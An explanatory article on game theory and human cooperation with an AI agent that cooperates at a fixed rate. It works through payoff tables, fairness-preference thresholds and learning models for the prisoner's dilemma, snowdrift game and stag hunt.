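# How people respond to an AI partner that cooperates at a fixed rate

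## The games, the fixed-rate partner and the meaning of convergence

A person plays fifty rounds of a simple game against an AI agent. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and their two choices determine how many points each earns. The agent has an 80% chance of cooperating in every round, whatever the person has done before, because its program draws a new random number each time and keeps no record of earlier rounds.

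A person paired with the agent may come to cooperate, since the agent mostly does. They may instead notice that the agent cooperates just as often however much they defect, and defect from then on, or they may settle somewhere in between. The tools for studying this come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The experiments go back nearly as far as the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the best-known game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

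Fifty rounds is a realistic length for a game. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), each participant played three games of fifty rounds against agents built on large language models, which the experimenters introduced as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. Fifty rounds is also short enough for luck to matter. An 80% agent cooperates forty times in fifty on average, but in about one game in three it cooperates in each of the first five rounds, so the person cannot yet tell it from an agent that always cooperates.

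### Payoffs and the three games

Four numbers describe such a game from one player's side, and each has a standard letter.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Person defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The partner faces the same four payoffs. In all the relevant games, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so R is above P. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons a player might still defect, greed and fear. Greed is a reason when T is above R, because the player then gains by defecting on a cooperator. Fear is a reason when P is above S, because a player who expects the partner to defect then does better to defect too.

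The **prisoner's dilemma** contains both, with T above R above P above S. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a homelier version. Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one; Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can hand over a cap or keep it. If the cap a person already owns is worth 1 point to them and the cap they covet is worth 2, the payoffs are these:

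| | Partner hands over cap | Partner keeps cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Person hands over cap** | 2 | 0 |
| **Person keeps cap** | 3 | 1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill gets one more point by keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose. So both keep their caps and get 1 point each, when a swap would have given them 2 each. Two rival firms face much the same problem when they set prices. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both lose when both do it.

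In the **snowdrift game** the greed remains and the fear goes. A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers, and each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* builds the payoffs from the benefit of getting home and the cost of the digging, which the drivers split if both dig. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2:

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in car |
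|---|---|---|
| **Person shovels** | 3 | 2 |
| **Person stays in car** | 4 | 0 |

Here T > R > S > P. A player does best to stay in the car if the partner shovels and to shovel if the partner stays put, since digging alone is better than spending the night on the road. Game theorists also call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma are closer than their stories suggest. If the cost of digging rises from 2 to 5, a lone shoveller gets −1, which is worse than the 0 for staying put. Fear is again a reason not to dig, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma even though the story is the same. *Evolution of Cooperation* draws the boundary where digging alone stops being worthwhile.

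The **stag hunt** has the fear without the greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can slip away to catch a hare alone. Rousseau sketched the scene in his *Discourse on Inequality*. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and two people chasing hares get in each other's way and take home only 2 apiece:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
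| **Person hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Person hunts hare** | 3 | 2 |

R is now the highest payoff, followed by T, P and S, and the best reply is to match the partner's move. A player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who will cooperate, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the partner will do. *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* gives the example of group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes.

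An agent that cooperates 80% of the time therefore poses a different problem in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a person the higher payoff whatever the agent's cooperation rate. In the other two games, the better move depends on that rate, and at the break-even rate both moves give the same average payoff.

### Fixed-rate and responsive partners

A fixed-rate partner cooperates with the same probability, q, in every round, whatever the other player does. A responsive partner's cooperation depends on what the other player has done. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

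Three numbers define the distinction exactly for simple partners: the partner's probability of cooperating in the first round, after the person cooperates, and after the person defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this scheme to describe simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran in 1992.

| Partner | First round | After the person cooperates | After the person defects |
|---|---|---|---|
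| Fixed rate, q = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

A partner is fixed-rate when its three numbers are equal. Agents that always cooperate (q = 1) or never cooperate (q = 0) therefore count as fixed-rate partners, although their choices are not random.

A partner can act partly at random and still respond to the player. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 young West Germans play three games of a hundred rounds each against a computer that repeated the player's last move with a probability of either 5/8 or 7/8, and otherwise did the opposite. Players couldn't be sure of any single move, but the 7/8 version would cooperate seven times in eight with a player who always cooperated and only one time in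 eight with a player who always defected. Players could therefore influence how often the computer cooperated, which they can't do with an agent that cooperates at a fixed 80% rate.

Some responsive programs are more elaborate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) analyses an experiment in which people played sixty rounds against a program whose chance of cooperating depended on both players' moves in the previous round.

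A person can find it hard to tell a fixed-rate partner from one that reacts to their choices. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in about 80% of rounds against someone who does the same, so its overall record looks like that of an agent fixed at 80%. The difference shows in what the partner does after each of the person's choices. If someone cooperates thirty times and defects twenty times against the 80% agent, it will cooperate in the next round about 24 times after their cooperation and about 16 times after their defection, which is the same proportion. Tit-for-tat would copy each choice in the next round. A person who never defects cannot make this comparison, and will see the same fifty rounds from tit-for-tat as from an agent that always cooperates.

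Older psychology research uses different terms for responsive and fixed strategies. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a 1970 thesis by O'Grady, calls them "contingent" and "noncontingent", and Hartman's thesis on the same game treats "noncontingent" and "unresponsive" as synonyms. O'Grady assigned 120 people to play 150 rounds against a simulated partner of one type or the other, which followed its strategy at a level of either .7 or .9. Some experimenters at the time used a list of moves drawn up beforehand. In a 1967 experiment by Halpin and Pilisuk that O'Grady describes, the list held 138 cooperative moves and 62 defections. Such a list fixes the total exactly, while an agent drawing random numbers only comes close to it, but both ignore the person's moves, which is the property that matters for studying how people respond.

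In the laboratory, an experimenter can set the rate. Elsewhere, a developer might build it into a product, or a regulator might prescribe it, such as a minimum share of encounters in which an automated car must give way. The user could also choose it. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) models a game in which several players pay into a common pot. A player sets the probability that nearby AI agents will contribute, and the agents bear the cost of contributing. These parties may want different rates, and the person who encounters the AI may know the rate, guess at it or not know that there is one.

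### One round or many

In a one-shot game, two players meet and choose only once. With no history to go on, a person facing an AI agent must rely on their beliefs about such agents in general, or on what someone has told them about this one. In a repeated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each sees what the other did. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, used both formats to study human cooperation with an artificial agent.

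Repeated games end in one of two ways. In some, the players know the number of rounds in advance, as with our fifty, so they know which round is the last and that nobody can respond to what happens in it. In others, each round has some chance of being followed by another. If that chance is 98%, games last fifty rounds on average, but players cannot tell during any round whether it is the last.

When two people play each other, repetition matters mostly because each can reward or punish the other in later rounds. A fixed-rate partner cooperates with the same probability, q, whatever the person does, so playing more rounds gives the person better evidence about q but no influence over it.

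Repetition also lets two people take turns. In the snowdrift table above, two drivers who shovel on alternate days average 3 points, the same as if they always shoveled together. A fixed-rate partner rules this out too, because it moves at random regardless of whose turn it is.

In a third arrangement, common in the theory, people keep playing but with a new partner each time. Guo and colleagues use it for a large population in which anyone may meet either a human or an AI agent. Each encounter is a one-shot game, but people can still learn over time by copying others who did well. For such a population, x is the human cooperation rate and y is the number of AI agents per human.

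### What "converge" can mean

Researchers who write that behaviour converged may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In the plainest sense of convergence, **one person's choices settle**. After some experimenting, the person in our example defects in every round from 20 to 50, or cooperates in all of them. Someone who keeps cooperating in a random 60% of rounds has also settled, on a rate rather than a single move. How long a run of similar choices must be to count as settling is a matter of judgement. In *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, Santa-Barbara (1971) set explicit criteria for calling play a stable state of cooperation or of conflict, then asked what had led up to it.

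Researchers more often report that a group's average settles, which is a weaker finding than it looks. Suppose a hundred people each play fifty rounds against the 80% agent, and half of their 5,000 moves are cooperative. At least three quite different groups could produce that average.

| What the hundred people do | Cooperative moves, whole group | Cooperative moves, each person |
|---|---|---|
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 2,500 | 50 or 0 |
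| Everyone tosses a coin in every round | about 2,500 | mostly between 18 and 32 |
| Everyone cooperates for 25 rounds, then defects for 25 | 2,500 | 25 |

No one in the first group meets the agent halfway, even though the group's average is 50%. In the last group, everyone has converged on defection, but averaging over the whole game hides this. Plotting the average for each round reveals the convergence in the last group, but the other two groups both produce a flat line at 50%, so telling them apart requires data on each person's choices across rounds. A one-shot experiment records only one choice per participant. If fifty out of a hundred cooperate, researchers can't tell whether those fifty would always cooperate or chose at random and happened to cooperate.

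The distinction affects what would happen if the agent's rate changed. Many people may be conditional cooperators, who cooperate if their partner cooperates often enough or if they expect it to. Suppose half the group require a rate of at least 70% and the other half require at least 90%. Once they have learned the agent's rate, only the first half would cooperate with an 80% agent, but everyone would cooperate with a 95% agent. If the same split came from people who cooperate or defect on principle, raising the rate would not change anyone's behavior.

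People can also make the same move for different reasons. A person may defect because they expect their partner to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to profit from that, which is exploitation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used bots that always cooperate, never cooperate or play tit-for-tat. It distinguishes the two motives by comparing each participant's choice in a prisoner's dilemma with the choice they predicted for their partner.

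In the theoretical work, convergence usually means that **a population reaches a stable mix** of cooperators and defectors. The mix is stable if x, the share of humans who cooperate, drifts back after a small disturbance. This share can settle at 0, at 1 or in between; *Evolution of Cooperation* describes a snowdrift population that settles with some individuals cooperating and others defecting. Individuals can keep changing their choices after the population has converged, because x stays the same if as many people switch from cooperating to defecting each day as switch the other way.

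## Theory: what the payoffs predict for one person and one partner

For one person facing one fixed-rate partner, the payoffs give a definite prediction. Suppose first that the person cares only about their own points. If the partner cooperates at rate q, cooperating earns R in a share q of the rounds and S in the rest, so it averages qR + (1 − q)S. Defecting averages qT + (1 − q)P. The difference is the gain from cooperating:

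gain = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

As q rises from 0 to 1, the gain changes in a straight line. It is S − P against a partner that never cooperates and R − T against one that always does. The person's best choice depends on whether that line crosses zero, and in which direction.

### Three worked examples

The numbers here are illustrations. Other payoffs in the same order would give the same kind of answer with different thresholds.

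In the prisoner's dilemma, T is above R and P is above S, so the line is below zero at both ends and everywhere between them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in the computer tournaments he ran around 1980. With these payoffs, cooperating earns 3q a round and defecting earns 1 + 4q, so cooperating always earns 1 + q less. Against an agent that cooperates 80% of the time, that means 2.4 points a round instead of 4.2. The person earns more with a more cooperative agent whichever move they choose, but the gap between the moves widens from 1 point at q = 0 to 2 points at q = 1. With other payoffs, the gap can stay constant or narrow. In the cap-swapping game, keeping the cap is worth 1 extra point at every rate, and where fear is stronger than greed, the gap narrows as q rises but never closes.

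In the other two games the ends of the line have opposite signs, so it crosses zero once, at the break-even rate:

break-even rate = (P − S) / (R − T − S + P)

The stag hunt and snowdrift payoffs below are ones that Guo and colleagues use.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Gain from cooperating | Cooperating pays if | Average per round at q = 0.8 (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | −1 − q | never | 2.4 / 4.2 |
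| Stag hunt | 0.6, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.6q − 0.2 | q is above 1/3 | 0.76 / 0.48 |
| Snowdrift | 1.2, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.7q | q is below 5/7 | 0.90 / 0.96 |

An agent that cooperates more often makes cooperation more attractive in the stag hunt but less attractive in the snowdrift game. The break-even rate in each game depends on the payoffs. For the stag hunt with the previous section's payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 0), it is 2/3, so an agent that cooperates 50% of the time is not reliable enough there, although it is in the other stag hunt.

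A person who cares only about points should never settle on a mix of cooperating and defecting, except exactly at the break-even rate, where every mix earns the same. Some of these predictions rest on small differences in payoff. In the snowdrift example, always cooperating with the 80% agent earns only 0.06 points a round less than always defecting, or 3 points less over fifty rounds, in which a constant defector earns about 48. In roughly 6% of such games, the agent happens to defect so often that a constant cooperator would have done better. People who learn gradually or noisily could easily miss a difference that small.

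The person also does not need to know the exact rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate does not affect their best choice. In the other games, they only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even rate. For a single round, their average estimate is enough, so someone who thinks the agent's cooperation rate is equally likely to be 60% or 100% should act as if it were 80%.

### Why playing again changes nothing

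Repetition matters in games where, as Axelrod (2000) describes, players can base each move on what has happened so far. A fixed-rate partner doesn't punish or reward earlier moves, so the person starts every round with the same prospects.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a person who cooperates in k of fifty rounds with the 80% agent expects 210 − 1.8k points in total. Each cooperative round lowers the expected total by 1.8 points, whenever it comes, and no later gain offsets the loss. Knowing when the game ends doesn't change this.

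| Fifty rounds, payoffs 5/3/1/0 | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed 80% agent (average) | 120 | 210 |
| Against tit-for-tat | 150 | 54 |

Tit-for-tat discourages defection by defecting in the next round. A partner that copies the other player's last move only some of the time must do so often enough to have the same effect, and how often depends on the payoffs.

Each entry in Axelrod's tournament also played a fixed-rate program called RANDOM, which cooperated half the time whatever its opponent did. A program that always defected against RANDOM would average 3 points a round, the same as each player earns when both always cooperate.

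All this assumes that the person knows the partner is unresponsive. They can learn its cooperation rate whichever move they choose, but they have to vary their own moves to find out whether it reacts. Someone who thinks they may be facing tit-for-tat has a good reason to cooperate for a while. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, recall a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that even a very small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat can keep two self-interested players cooperating until the last few rounds. So early cooperation with a fixed-rate agent can be reasonable, even though it is a mistake. It should fade as the person notices that the agent's cooperation rate doesn't depend on what they do.

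### People who care about the other player's payoff

The prediction that everyone will defect fails even when both players are people. Charness and colleagues had 348 people each make a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma against an anonymous partner. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R ranged from $3 to $6 across sessions. Selfish players should always defect at these values, but 23% of people cooperated when R was $3 and 60% did when it was $6.

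One explanation is that some people dislike unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned this idea into a model in 1999. For two players, a person's satisfaction is:

own payoff − α × (how far behind the other player) − β × (how far ahead)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The weight on being behind, α, is a kind of envy, and the weight on being ahead, β, is a kind of guilt. A person who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

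Suppose both weights are 0.6 in the 5/3/1/0 game. When both players make the same move, they earn the same, so the person's satisfaction is not reduced. When only one defects, their payoffs differ by 5, so the person's satisfaction falls by 0.6 × 5 = 3, whether the person or the partner defected.

| Person's satisfaction | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 3 | −3 |
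| **Person defects** | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are ordered as in a stag hunt. The person would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, and their worst outcome is being the only one to cooperate. The break-even formula gives 4/5, so this person has become a conditional cooperator who cooperates once the agent's rate reaches 80%.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the same steps give the threshold:

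q = [P − S + α(T − S)] / [R − T − S + P + (α + β)(T − S)]

This holds only if β is above (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4 with payoffs of 5/3/1/0. Below that level, guilt doesn't outweigh the extra points from exploiting a cooperator, so no cooperation rate is high enough. Envy raises the rate the agent needs, because it makes the agent's defections more painful. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the weights, nobody in this game should cooperate with an agent whose rate is below two thirds.

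Fehr and Schmidt also proposed a rough distribution of the weights, which they chose to fit experiments on bargaining. If the people with the most envy also have the most guilt, as they assume in one calculation, the 5/3/1/0 game gives these thresholds:

| Share of people | α (behind) | β (ahead) | Cooperates if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | never |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 86% |
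| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 95% |

In such a group, nobody would cooperate with an agent that cooperates 80% of the time, 30% of people would cooperate with one that cooperates 90% of the time, and only 40% would cooperate even with one that always cooperates.

### How far to trust the threshold

Charness and colleagues recorded choices that can be used to check the model. For each value of R, the model gives the minimum guilt a person would need to cooperate, and Fehr and Schmidt's distribution gives the share of people with at least that much.

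| R | β needed | Share with enough guilt | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.67 | 0% | 23% |
| $4 | 0.50 | 40% | 34% |
| $5 | 0.33 | 40% | 51% |
| $6 | 0.17 | 70% | 60% |

The model predicts the right direction, but people cooperated more than it can easily explain. The third column gives only an upper limit on cooperation, since people with enough guilt must also expect enough cooperation. At R = $6, even the most easily persuaded group would need to expect a cooperation rate of 73%. The actual rate was 60%, and participants' guesses were close to the true rates. Cooperators did expect more cooperation than defectors did, which helps explain the gap a little. Charness and colleagues mention that people may also bring habits from repeated dealings to a one-shot game. Such habits needn't depend on guilt, so they might carry over to a machine.

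The average person also falls short of the threshold in estimates from other experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined results from 40 articles and found a mean weight of 0.331 on being ahead and 0.467 on being behind. A person with those weights would never cooperate in the 5/3/1/0 game, even with a partner who always did. But people varied widely, so some would have enough guilt to cooperate with such a partner.

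Suppose an altruist adds half of the partner's points to their own. In the 5/3/1/0 game, the four outcomes are then worth 5 (defecting alone), 4.5 (mutual cooperation), 2.5 (cooperating alone) and 1.5 (mutual defection), which is the order of a snowdrift game. This person cooperates if the agent's rate is below two thirds and defects if it is higher, because their cooperation does the partner more good when the partner defects. Raising the agent's rate would make people who dislike inequality more likely to cooperate and altruists of this kind less likely, so experiments that vary the rate could help to tell the two motives apart. Results from a recent trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another to share, favor inequity aversion. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) doubled the first player's starting money, and the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%,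 as it should if people dislike falling behind.

The threshold also applies only if people compare payoffs round by round. Someone might instead compare the totals at the end of fifty rounds. Each round in which only one player defects shifts the difference between the totals by 5 points in that player's favor, so the totals stay level on average if the person cooperates as often as the agent does. Against the 80% agent, each extra round of cooperation lowers the person's expected payoff by 1.8 points and shifts the difference by 5 points in the agent's favor. While the person is ahead, that is worth doing if β is above 0.36. A person with both weights at 0.6 would then settle at about 80% cooperation, so an intermediate cooperation rate can arise without confusion or inertia.

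The same rate can arise if the person sees the agent's move before choosing. With both weights at 0.6, they copy the agent's move and so cooperate in about 80% of rounds. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who moved second often cooperated if the first player had cooperated, but almost never if the first player had defected.

### If people mind exploiting a machine less

A person may feel less guilty about coming out ahead of a machine than of another human. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) estimated that people put a weight of 0.35 on being ahead of another person and about zero on being ahead of a machine whose earnings went to nobody. In the 5/3/1/0 game, if α stays at 0.6 and β, the weight on being ahead, falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the agent's cooperation rate above which the person cooperates rises from 80% to 89%.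 It is 94% when β is 0.45, and when β is below 0.4 the person defects whatever the agent's rate.

Envy might fall too, which would lower the threshold. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people disliked being behind a machine as much as being behind a person, but Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, report a lack of envy towards robots among people who worked alongside them. If β fell to 0.5 and α to 0.1, the threshold would be 75%, lower than when both are 0.6. But once β is below 0.4, the person will not cooperate however little envy they feel, because they prefer to exploit even an agent that never defects.

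Fehr and Schmidt's discussion gives reasons to expect both weights to change. They leave it to experiments to determine whom people compare themselves with, and a person who doesn't compare themselves with a machine has two weights of zero. They also describe an experiment by Blount in which one player could accept a proposed split of money or leave both players with nothing. People accepted worse splits when they knew that a random device, not the other player, had chosen the offer. A fixed-rate agent is a random device, so someone who knows this may see its defections as bad luck and its cooperation as no favor.

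A loss of guilt towards machines should reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where defecting on a cooperator earns more points, but make little difference in a stag hunt with a reliable agent. In the snowdrift example, someone with α and β both at 0.6 digs alongside the 80% agent, but stays in the car if β is zero. In the stag hunt example, someone with α = 0.6 and no guilt still cooperates with the 80% agent, since their threshold is 63% and defecting on a cooperator only loses them points.

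## Theory: how the way people learn changes the prediction

So far, we have assumed that the person knows which move is better. Most people playing an unfamiliar game learn this by trial and error, and how they learn can matter as much as the payoffs. In the 5/3/1/0 prisoner's dilemma with an agent that cooperates 80% of the time, a person might never cooperate, cooperate in half the rounds or cooperate in 85% of them, depending on how they learn.

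### Learning from average payoffs

The simplest learner keeps a running average of what each move has earned and usually picks the move with the higher average. Against the 80% agent, the averages approach 2.4 points for cooperating and 4.2 for defecting, so the person ends up defecting. The same happens at every other rate, and the person doesn't need to know that the agent ignores their moves.

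This learning can be quick. After one try of each move, there is a 16% chance that cooperation looks better, which happens only if it earned 3 and defection earned 1. After five tries of each, the chance of a wrong ranking is about 2%. But the person has to keep trying both moves. Someone who tries each once, gets that unlucky result, and from then on always picks the move with the better average will almost certainly keep cooperating. Cooperation averages about 2.4, which is more than the 1 they got from defection, so they don't try defection again and find out that the 1 was bad luck.

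Learning programs usually avoid this trap by making a random move now and then. A person who did so in 10% of rounds would settle at 5% cooperation. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) simulated pairs of such learners, which also took the previous round into account, and compared them with data from lab experiments. The simulated learners and the people learned to cooperate under similar conditions, although the experiments covered only a narrow range of payoffs. Cooperation could benefit a player in those games because the partner responded to it. With a fixed-rate partner, the same learner would end up defecting.

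### Rules based on the last round

Some people may instead follow a simple rule about what just happened. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, give a formula for the long-run behavior of two players who each react to the other's last move. When one of them has a fixed rate, it reduces to:

long-run cooperation = d + q(c − d)

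Here c is the person's chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates, and d is their chance after it defects. For tit-for-tat, c is 1 and d is 0, so the person cooperates at the agent's rate, q. A generous tit-for-tat player, who forgives a quarter of defections, cooperates in 85% of rounds when the agent cooperates in 80%.

Tit-for-tat earns 2.76 points a round against the 80% agent, compared with 4.2 for constant defection. A person who learns which rule earns more, and not just which move, would therefore give up tit-for-tat. The long-run cooperation rate of q applies only to people who keep using tit-for-tat.

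A harsher rule, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the partner first defects and then defect forever. With the 80% agent, the first defection comes in round 5 on average. The long-run cooperation rate is zero for any q below 1 and 100% at q = 1, but fifty rounds may be too few to distinguish a q just below 1 from q = 1, because an agent that cooperates 99% of the time gets through fifty rounds without defecting in about 60% of games.

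Win-stay-lose-shift players repeat their move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switch after a bad one (1 or 0). They get a good payoff exactly when the agent cooperates, so the chances for their next move are:

| | Cooperates next | Defects next |
|---|---|---|
| **Has just cooperated** | q | 1 − q |
| **Has just defected** | 1 − q | q |

If x is the chance that the person cooperates in this round, their chance of cooperating in the next round is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). For any q below 1, this chance stays the same from round to round only if it is one half. Each round multiplies the distance from one half by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 for the 80% agent. Someone who starts by cooperating therefore has an 80% chance of cooperating in round 2, 68% in round 3 and 54% in round 6. With an agent that never cooperates, the person alternates between the two moves, so their cooperation rate also averages one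 half. With an agent that always cooperates, the person is never disappointed and repeats their first move forever.

Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift each lead to the same rate of cooperation in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game as in the first game. In all three games, a player earns more whenever the partner cooperates than whenever it defects, so a win-stay-lose-shift player can still treat the partner's cooperation as a win. The choice of game changes the prediction only for people who compare what they earn from cooperating with what they earn from defecting.

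### Noisy best replies

People who do compare the moves may do so imperfectly. A common way to model this is the logit rule, under which the better move is more likely but not certain:

chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gain))

The gain from cooperating is −1 − q in this game, and λ is the person's sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high λ they always make the better move. With λ = 1, cooperation falls from 27% when the agent never cooperates (q = 0) to 14% at q = 0.8 and 12% at q = 1. A more generous agent gets less cooperation because the person gains more by defecting, and people are more likely to notice a larger difference in payoffs.

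With other payoffs, cooperation can rise as the agent becomes more generous. The gain from cooperating changes with q at the rate R − T − S + P, which is −1 for the payoffs above. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which still form a prisoner's dilemma, it is +1, and cooperation rises from 12% to 27% as q increases. With 4, 3, 1 and 0 it is zero, and cooperation stays at 27% whatever the agent does. So if cooperation falls when an experimenter raises the agent's cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can't conclude that people resent or abuse generosity, because the choice of payoffs could produce the same result.

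### Aspirations and locking into cooperation

Another family of models assumes even less about what people know. In the Bush-Mosteller model (1955), a person has an aspiration level, the payoff they regard as good enough. They become more likely to repeat a move after a payoff above that level, and less likely after one below it. They use only their own payoffs and need not know that they have a partner.

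Suppose the aspiration level is 2. The strength of a payoff's effect is its distance from 2, divided by 3 (the largest possible distance) and multiplied by a learning rate between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a payoff of 3 for cooperating raises the person's chance of cooperating by one sixth of the gap between that chance and 100%. A payoff of 0 for cooperating cuts the chance by a third.

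Flache and Macy (2002) found that two such learners can reach lasting cooperation by chance, which they call stochastic collusion. If both happen to cooperate several times in a row, each success makes the next more likely, until neither has much chance of defecting. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated this with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, almost all simulated pairs had locked into cooperation after 512 rounds, but at a rate of 1/16 they were still cooperating about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds. A long-run result may therefore not apply to a game of fifty rounds.

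A fixed-rate partner makes locking in harder, because it doesn't become more cooperative as the run continues. The 80% agent defects once every five rounds on average. At a learning rate of 0.5, each defection lowers a near-certain cooperator's chance of cooperating to about 67%. If the person then defects and earns 5, that chance halves. A slow learner with an aspiration of 2 ends up cooperating about 11% of the time with this agent, 27% with a 50% agent and 41% with one that never cooperates.

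An agent that always cooperates is the exception, because both moves then satisfy the person and they can settle on either. If they start with a 90% chance of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5, there is a 54% chance that they never defect. With a much lower learning rate, they would almost always drift to defection, since the payoff of 5 for defecting has three times the effect of the payoff of 3 for cooperating.

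The level of the aspiration matters too. Consider a person who reacts at full strength, always repeating a move that satisfied them and always switching after one that didn't:

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that satisfy | Long-run cooperation, q below 1 | With the 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | all | first move forever | 0% or 100% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3, 5 | 1/2 | 50% |
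| Between 3 and 5 | 5 | (1 − q)/(2 − q) | 17% |

A person whose aspiration is between 1 and 3 plays win-stay-lose-shift. If the aspiration is between 0 and 1, the person plays something close to grim trigger, because they are disappointed only when they cooperate and their partner defects, so they never have a reason to stop defecting.

Some evidence supports the lower range. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of 100 learners on a grid, each playing the 5/3/1/0 game with four neighbors. With aspirations between 0 and 1, the simulations reproduced a pattern from human experiments. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbors had cooperated, while people who had just defected took little notice of their neighbors. Learners like these would look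 like conditional cooperators but drift towards defection with any agent that sometimes defects. However, the simulations matched average behavior in groups, so they are only indirect evidence about one person playing with one agent.

Aspirations can also change with experience. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, the aspiration level moved 30% of the way towards the latest payoff after every round, and 2% of moves were accidental errors. Over 1,000 rounds, these learners rarely cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and they earned more than 4.5 points a round. A person who regularly earns 3 comes to expect 3. An accidental defection then earns 5, more than they expected, and after a few more defections they expect nearly 5 and find 3 disappointing. People whose expectations adjust like this would not keep cooperating for long.

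### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

All these learners respond only to their own payoffs or to the partner's moves. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* compares a selfish learner with one that also cares about the other player's payoff. Both start with some strategy and repeatedly consider a small random change to it. The selfish learner adopts the change if it raises their own payoff. The fairness-minded learner sometimes asks whether it raises the two players' total and sometimes whether it narrows the gap between them. The chance of looking at the total is:

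e^(−(payoff gap)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the person's tolerance of inequality. When the players are nearly level, the learner mostly tries to raise the total. As the gap grows, closing it takes priority.

Against a fixed-rate partner, the selfish learner ends up defecting, as does a person who learns from average payoffs. The fairness-minded learner ends up cooperating at close to the agent's rate, q. In the 5/3/1/0 game, someone who cooperates at rate x earns an average of 5(q − x) points a round more than the agent, so they earn the same when x equals q. Their combined points always rise with x, which leads the fairness-minded learner to cooperate slightly more often than the agent. With a tolerance of 0.1, this learner would settle about two percentage points above q.

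The fairness-minded rule had a much larger effect when two learners faced each other in the simulations. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of them, most pairs came to cooperate, because the fairness-minded learner learned to cooperate conditionally, which made cooperation worthwhile for the selfish one. A learner who cared only about the two players' total points tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish partner exploited it. A selfish learner can exploit a fixed-rate agent with q = 1 in the same way, since that agent always cooperates.

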